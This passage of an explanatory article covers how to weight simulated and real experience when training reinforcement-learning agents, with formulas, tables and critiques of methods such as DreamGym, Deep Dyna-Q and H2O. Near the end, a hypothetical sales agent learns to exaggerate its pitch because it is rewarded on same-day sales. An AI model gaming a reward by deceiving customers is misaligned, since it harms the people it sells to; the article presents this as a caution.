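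$$w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n + b^2} = \frac{s^2/b^2}{s^2/b^2 + n}.$$

The last expression means that the simulator is worth s²/b² real customers, or 100 when s = 1 and b = 0.1. The table gives the typical error (the root of the expected squared error) for these values.

| Real customers | Best weight on simulator | Error, real data only | Error, best weight | Error, weight fixed at 0.5 |
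|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.316 | 0.095 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The simulator removes most of the error when a shop has 10 real customers, but almost none when it has 10,000. With 10,000, a shop that still gives the simulator half the weight has five times the error of a shop that ignores it. More real customers can't fix this, because half of the simulator's bias remains in the estimate.

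The same arithmetic applies to purchases. If 3 percent of customers buy, s² is about 0.029, so a simulator that is off by 0.3 percentage points is worth about 3,200 real customers. That would help a small shop a lot but would barely help a large one.

The formula requires b, and the shop can estimate it only by comparing the simulator with real customers. In the example with 100 customers, this comparison has a standard error of 0.1, as large as b. The shop could easily measure b as 0 and put all its weight on the simulator, or measure b as 0.2 and give the simulator a weight of only 0.2. Once the shop has enough customers to measure b well, it no longer needs the simulator for that offer. It can't safely reuse the estimate for another offer, because simulators tend to be least accurate about offers the company has rarely made.

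*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It shows that data from an environment with slightly different transitions don't, in general, reduce the amount of real data an agent needs, unless the agent has some information about the difference. With prior knowledge of how large the difference is, the paper's algorithm does better than learning from real data alone.

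### Fitting the simulator to real behaviour

Real experience can also make b smaller. One approach keeps the existing simulator and learns only a correction to it. *HyMOPO*, a variant of MOPO in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024), asks the simulator to predict the outcome of every recorded action and trains a network f on what is left over:

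$$s' = s'_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + f(s,a).$$

When simulated customers forget their past coupons, f can learn that real customers buy less after a run of good coupons, but only if the records contain such runs. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a paper on walking robots, finds that the data must cover what the new policy will do. A model trained on data from a single policy makes plausible but wrong predictions outside that data. The coverage doesn't have to be arbitrarily broad, though. A shop considering a daily coupon may learn more from a thousand customers who get one every day than from another million who get the usual offers.

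Dann and colleagues extend their error-seeking agent to simulators that must also learn the reward. The agent then collects real data wherever the simulator mispredicts either the customer's next state or the reward.

Nubank, a digital bank, has used real conversations to configure simulated customers for its chat agents. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used half of a set of 8,000 conversations to set up the simulated customers and the other half to check them. The simulated customers talked to four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had already deployed, and language models judged the conversations for faults such as failing to reissue a card. The simulated scores correlated highly with the scores from real conversations, though four versions is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

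The team then used the simulator to choose which agents to test on customers. It ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations and picked an open-weight model to replace GPT-5.2. In a live A/B test, the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, while satisfaction didn't change significantly. In an earlier test, an agent that the team had improved with the simulator scored 36.69 points higher on customer satisfaction (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors) than its predecessor. But that agent also handled a wider range of requests, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the simulator. Two of the co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

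In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar and Perelli (2026) at Amazon gave language models personas based on real users' activity. Their best configuration correctly predicted the direction of 75 to 80 percent of effects in 40 A/B tests, depending on the metric. These figures are probably a little too high because they come from the best of several configurations (the optimizer's curse).

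Neither company trained an agent on these customers. In the Berkeley experiment, which is more relevant to training, people preferred the assistant that had practised with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages. *SimGym*, which also builds its shoppers from real traffic, leaves such fine-tuning for future work.

### A little real practice after simulated practice

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and several universities, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which trains an agent in simulation and then briefly in the real environment. The researchers first trained a language model to simulate the environment, using public records of agents at work. Another model had added explanations to these records of why each action led to the next page. While the agent trains, the simulator receives the task, the history so far, the agent's latest action and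 a few similar past episodes. It reasons about what should happen, then writes a simplified version of the next page. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

The simulator also generates new tasks, using the kind of automatic curriculum described earlier. Without this curriculum, the agent's success rate in an online shop fell from 63.9 to 57.3 percent.

The researchers tested DreamGym on WebShop, a shopping website built for research, on ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks, and on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. They used three language models and two learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. For each benchmark, the table shows the average success rate, in percent, across the six combinations of model and algorithm.

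| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

Adding 5,000 real steps after simulated training raised success rates by about 7 or 8 points on WebShop and ALFWorld. These agents did slightly better on average than agents with 16 times as much real practice. But on WebArena, the real steps added almost nothing. WebArena has no reliable way to reset its websites between attempts, so it is a poor place to practise, and agents trained only there had the lowest success rate.

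The combination was behind real training in 3 of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, though never by more than 1.2 points, while Chen and colleagues write that it consistently beats real training. They also claim success rates above 30 percent on WebArena, but their own table has none above 14.5. The zero in the second row doesn't count the recorded steps that went into the simulator. "Real" here means the original benchmark, so these results are about imitating software, and no agent had to deal with a customer's reactions.

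### Practising on both at once

An agent can also alternate between real and simulated practice, so that each real conversation improves both the agent and the simulator. Sutton proposed this approach in 1990 and called it Dyna. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies it to an agent that books cinema tickets. The agent talks to a user and learns from the conversation. A small neural network learns from the same conversations to predict what the user will do next, whether she will end the dialogue, and what reward the agent will get. The agent then practises in several dialogues with this network before it talks to the next user.

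The experiment is old, its networks are tiny by today's standards, and each agent had only two training runs, but it is one of the few in which agents learned from people. Participants received a booking to make, talked to one of five agents that they could not choose, and said at the end whether it had succeeded. After 100 rounds, the success rate was zero for the agent that learned only from people and 55.6 percent for the one with ten simulated dialogues per round. After 200 rounds, the rates were 45.5 and 73.3 percent.

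Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with a programmed user instead of people. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Practice in each round | After 100 rounds | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" user only | 42.6 | 53.1 | 64.8 |
| Plus ten dialogues with a simulator that keeps learning | 66.2 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Plus ten dialogues with a simulator that never changes | 58.8 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
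| Ten times as many "real" dialogues | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 |

The simulator that never changed gave the agent a lead of 16 points after 100 rounds and none after 300. This fits the weighting formula, in which a fixed bias matters more as real experience accumulates. The simulator that kept learning remained useful because its errors shrank. Even so, the researchers used a rule of thumb to reduce the number of simulated dialogues late in training, because poor ones had started to hurt performance.

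The bonus-for-advertisements agent at ByteDance, which learned from both logged and imagined events, is a recent commercial example of joint training.

In *Sim and Real*, Di Castro Shashua, Di Castro and Mannor (2021) studied how much real and simulated experience to use. Their method stores the two separately and controls two rates: q, the share of new episodes that come from the real environment, and β, the share of training batches that come from the real store. Setting β higher than q gives scarce real episodes a larger share of training than of data collection.

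The experiment used a simulated robot arm that pushes an object across a table. The "real" environment was a second simulation with different friction. Training only in the first simulation failed. Training only in the "real" one took about 20,000 episodes to reach a 90 percent success rate. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the agent needed only about 10,000 "real" episodes. It failed when β was also 0.1, and it did worse with β at 0.9 than at 0.3 to 0.7.

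The order also mattered. Agents that trained in simulation first, then switched entirely to the real environment, needed many more real episodes than agents that mixed the two throughout. Starting in simulation and then switching to a mixture did better than mixing from the start. DreamGym's final stage uses only the real environment, so it might benefit from keeping some simulated practice, but nobody appears to have tested this.

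The drawback of a fixed share is that the agent learns to maximise

$$\beta\,J_r(\pi) + (1-\beta)\,J_s(\pi),$$

which isn't the real return unless β = 1. In the earlier discount example, the best discount for real customers was 10 percent, but the simulator favoured 25 percent. With β = 0.5, the agent settles on 14.3 percent and earns $10.82 per customer. This is much better than the $8.75 from simulated training alone, but it stays below the possible $11.00 however many real customers the shop adds. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, make the same objection to fixed mixtures, while acknowledging that carefully tuned ones often work surprisingly well.

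### Giving unrealistic cases less weight

A company could keep the realistic part of its simulated data and discard the rest. *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018) added a discriminator to the ticket-booking agent. The discriminator scores each simulated dialogue from 0 (clearly simulated) to 1 (clearly real), and the agent trains only on dialogues scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, which the discriminator can't reliably classify as simulated or real. Training again used a programmed user instead of real people.

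| Simulated dialogues per "real" one | Success after 100 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 78.7% |
| Four, unfiltered | 54.7% | 80.7% |
| Four, filtered | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Nine, unfiltered | 57.3% | 48.0% |
| Nine, filtered | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Nine, unfiltered, from a simulator that never changes | 34.7% | 0.0% |

Unfiltered simulated practice did far more damage here than in the original experiment, probably because Su and colleagues left out the rule that reduces simulated practice late in training. With nine simulated dialogues per real one, the filter prevented much of the damage. But by the end of training, both filtered agents had a lower success rate than the agent with no simulated practice. Each figure comes from only 150 test dialogues, so gaps of less than about 10 points may be due to chance. With nine simulated dialogues per real one, a discriminator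 that learned nothing did at least as well as the trained one, so it is doubtful that the filter worked by recognising realistic dialogues.

People then tried the agents, and the filtered agent did best. But these agents came from round 100, when the filtered agent was well ahead. The researchers report no test with people for the agents from round 300.

H2O replaces this yes-or-no filter with a weight for each simulated step. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, combine a fixed set of real records with unlimited practice in a simulator. They train two discriminators. One sees a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the probability p₁ that they come from the real records. The other sees only the state and action and gives a probability p₂. By Bayes' rule,

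$$\frac{P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)} = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\cdot\frac{1-p_2}{p_2},$$

and H2O multiplies the weight of the simulated step by this ratio. The p₂ term removes differences in how often the situation arises, so that only differences in the reaction count.

For example, suppose simulated customers buy after a third coupon in a row with probability 0.5 and real ones with probability 0.2, and the agent has the same number of cases from each group. Then p₂ = 0.5. For a purchase, p₁ = 0.2/0.7 = 0.29, so a simulated purchase gets a weight of 0.4. A simulated customer who doesn't buy gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted purchase rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which matches the real rate.

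H2O also makes the agent pessimistic about situations where the simulator is wrong. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. Training minimises

$$\kappa\Big[\log\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \text{weighted prediction error},$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty and ω is larger where simulated and real reactions differ more. The first term in the brackets lowers Q for those cases, and the second raises it for situations in the real records.

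The weights work only where real records exist. If the shop has never sent three coupons in a row, the discriminators have no real reactions to compare with the simulated ones, and the ratio is a guess. The method also assumes the records are correct. If a shop has a correct simulator but confounded records, such as those where coupons seemed to reduce sales, H2O's weights would make the simulator wrong.

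Niu and colleagues report that H2O outperformed other methods in physics simulations and on a real robot, but they didn't test it on customers. *H2O+* (2023) criticises the original as too conservative, because an agent must unlearn its low estimates before it can improve. It also criticises H2O for relying on an estimate of the simulator's error that takes a lot of computation and is often inaccurate.

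### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Hemo and colleagues avoid bias by estimating an action's value from real customers and using the simulator only to correct for chance differences in who was sampled, a statistical technique called a control variate. Suppose a shop tries an offer on 100 real customers and has the simulator predict what each will spend. The predictions average $10.40 for these 100 and $10.00 for all the shop's customers. The sample apparently contains slightly more big spenders than usual, so the shop subtracts up to $0.40 from the average spending it measured. If the simulator overstates everyone's spending by $3, both averages rise by $3 and the correction stays the same.

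In general, if f is the real outcome and h the simulator's prediction, the shop averages

$$f - \lambda\,\big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big),$$

which has the same mean as f for any fixed λ. With the best λ, the variance falls by a share ρ², where ρ is the correlation between f and h. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81 percent of the variance, and one of 0.5 removes 25 percent. Even a badly biased simulator can therefore help, as long as it can tell who will spend more.

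The researchers apply this to each step of training. They prove that the expected update is the same as with real data alone, and that the variance is never higher when λ is chosen optimally. The proof assumes a known ratio between how often each situation arises in reality and how often it arises in the simulator. In tests with simulated robots, the method matched or beat ordinary mixing.

The method may help much less with customers. The simulator can correct for which customers happened to be in the sample, but not for chance in whether a particular customer buys this week, and when purchases are rare, most of the noise comes from that chance. The method also has to put the simulator in exactly the same state as the real environment. That is easy for a robot with known joint positions and speeds, but a shop knows only part of a customer's state.

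### Why real customers are hard to learn from

The formulas so far treat real data as noisy but correct, but data from customers can be wrong, partly because outcomes arrive late. Suppose an honest sales pitch persuades 10 percent of customers, of whom 5 percent return the product, and an exaggerated pitch persuades 12 percent, of whom 30 percent return it. The honest pitch leads to 9.5 lasting sales per hundred customers and the exaggerated one to 8.4. An agent that learns every evening from that day's sales will learn to exaggerate. If it waits for a 30-day return period to end, it will learn to use the honest pitch, but from data that is a month old.

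Purchases are also rare. A shop needs about 54,000 customers in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 3.0 to 3.3 percent. An agent in training makes thousands of small changes to its policy and can't test each one this way. Benomar and Perelli say one reason to use simulation is that each live test takes weeks of measurement.

Customers change over time, so old records are biased too. We can apply the weighting formula to them by treating last year's customers as a simulator of this year's. If the purchase rate has fallen from 3.3 to 3.0 percent, even a million old records are worth only about 3,200 current ones. NetEase's simulator was also less accurate when the team built it only from older records.

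Finally, an agent that learns from real customers makes its mistakes on them. Chen and colleagues point out that some actions on a live website, such as deleting an item, are impossible to undo. Alibaba's bidding agents won less value for advertisers while exploring, even within a safe band. The ticket-booking agent that learned only from people was still failing every participant after 100 rounds. The researchers had assigned those participants their bookings, but a shop's customers would probably have gone elsewhere.
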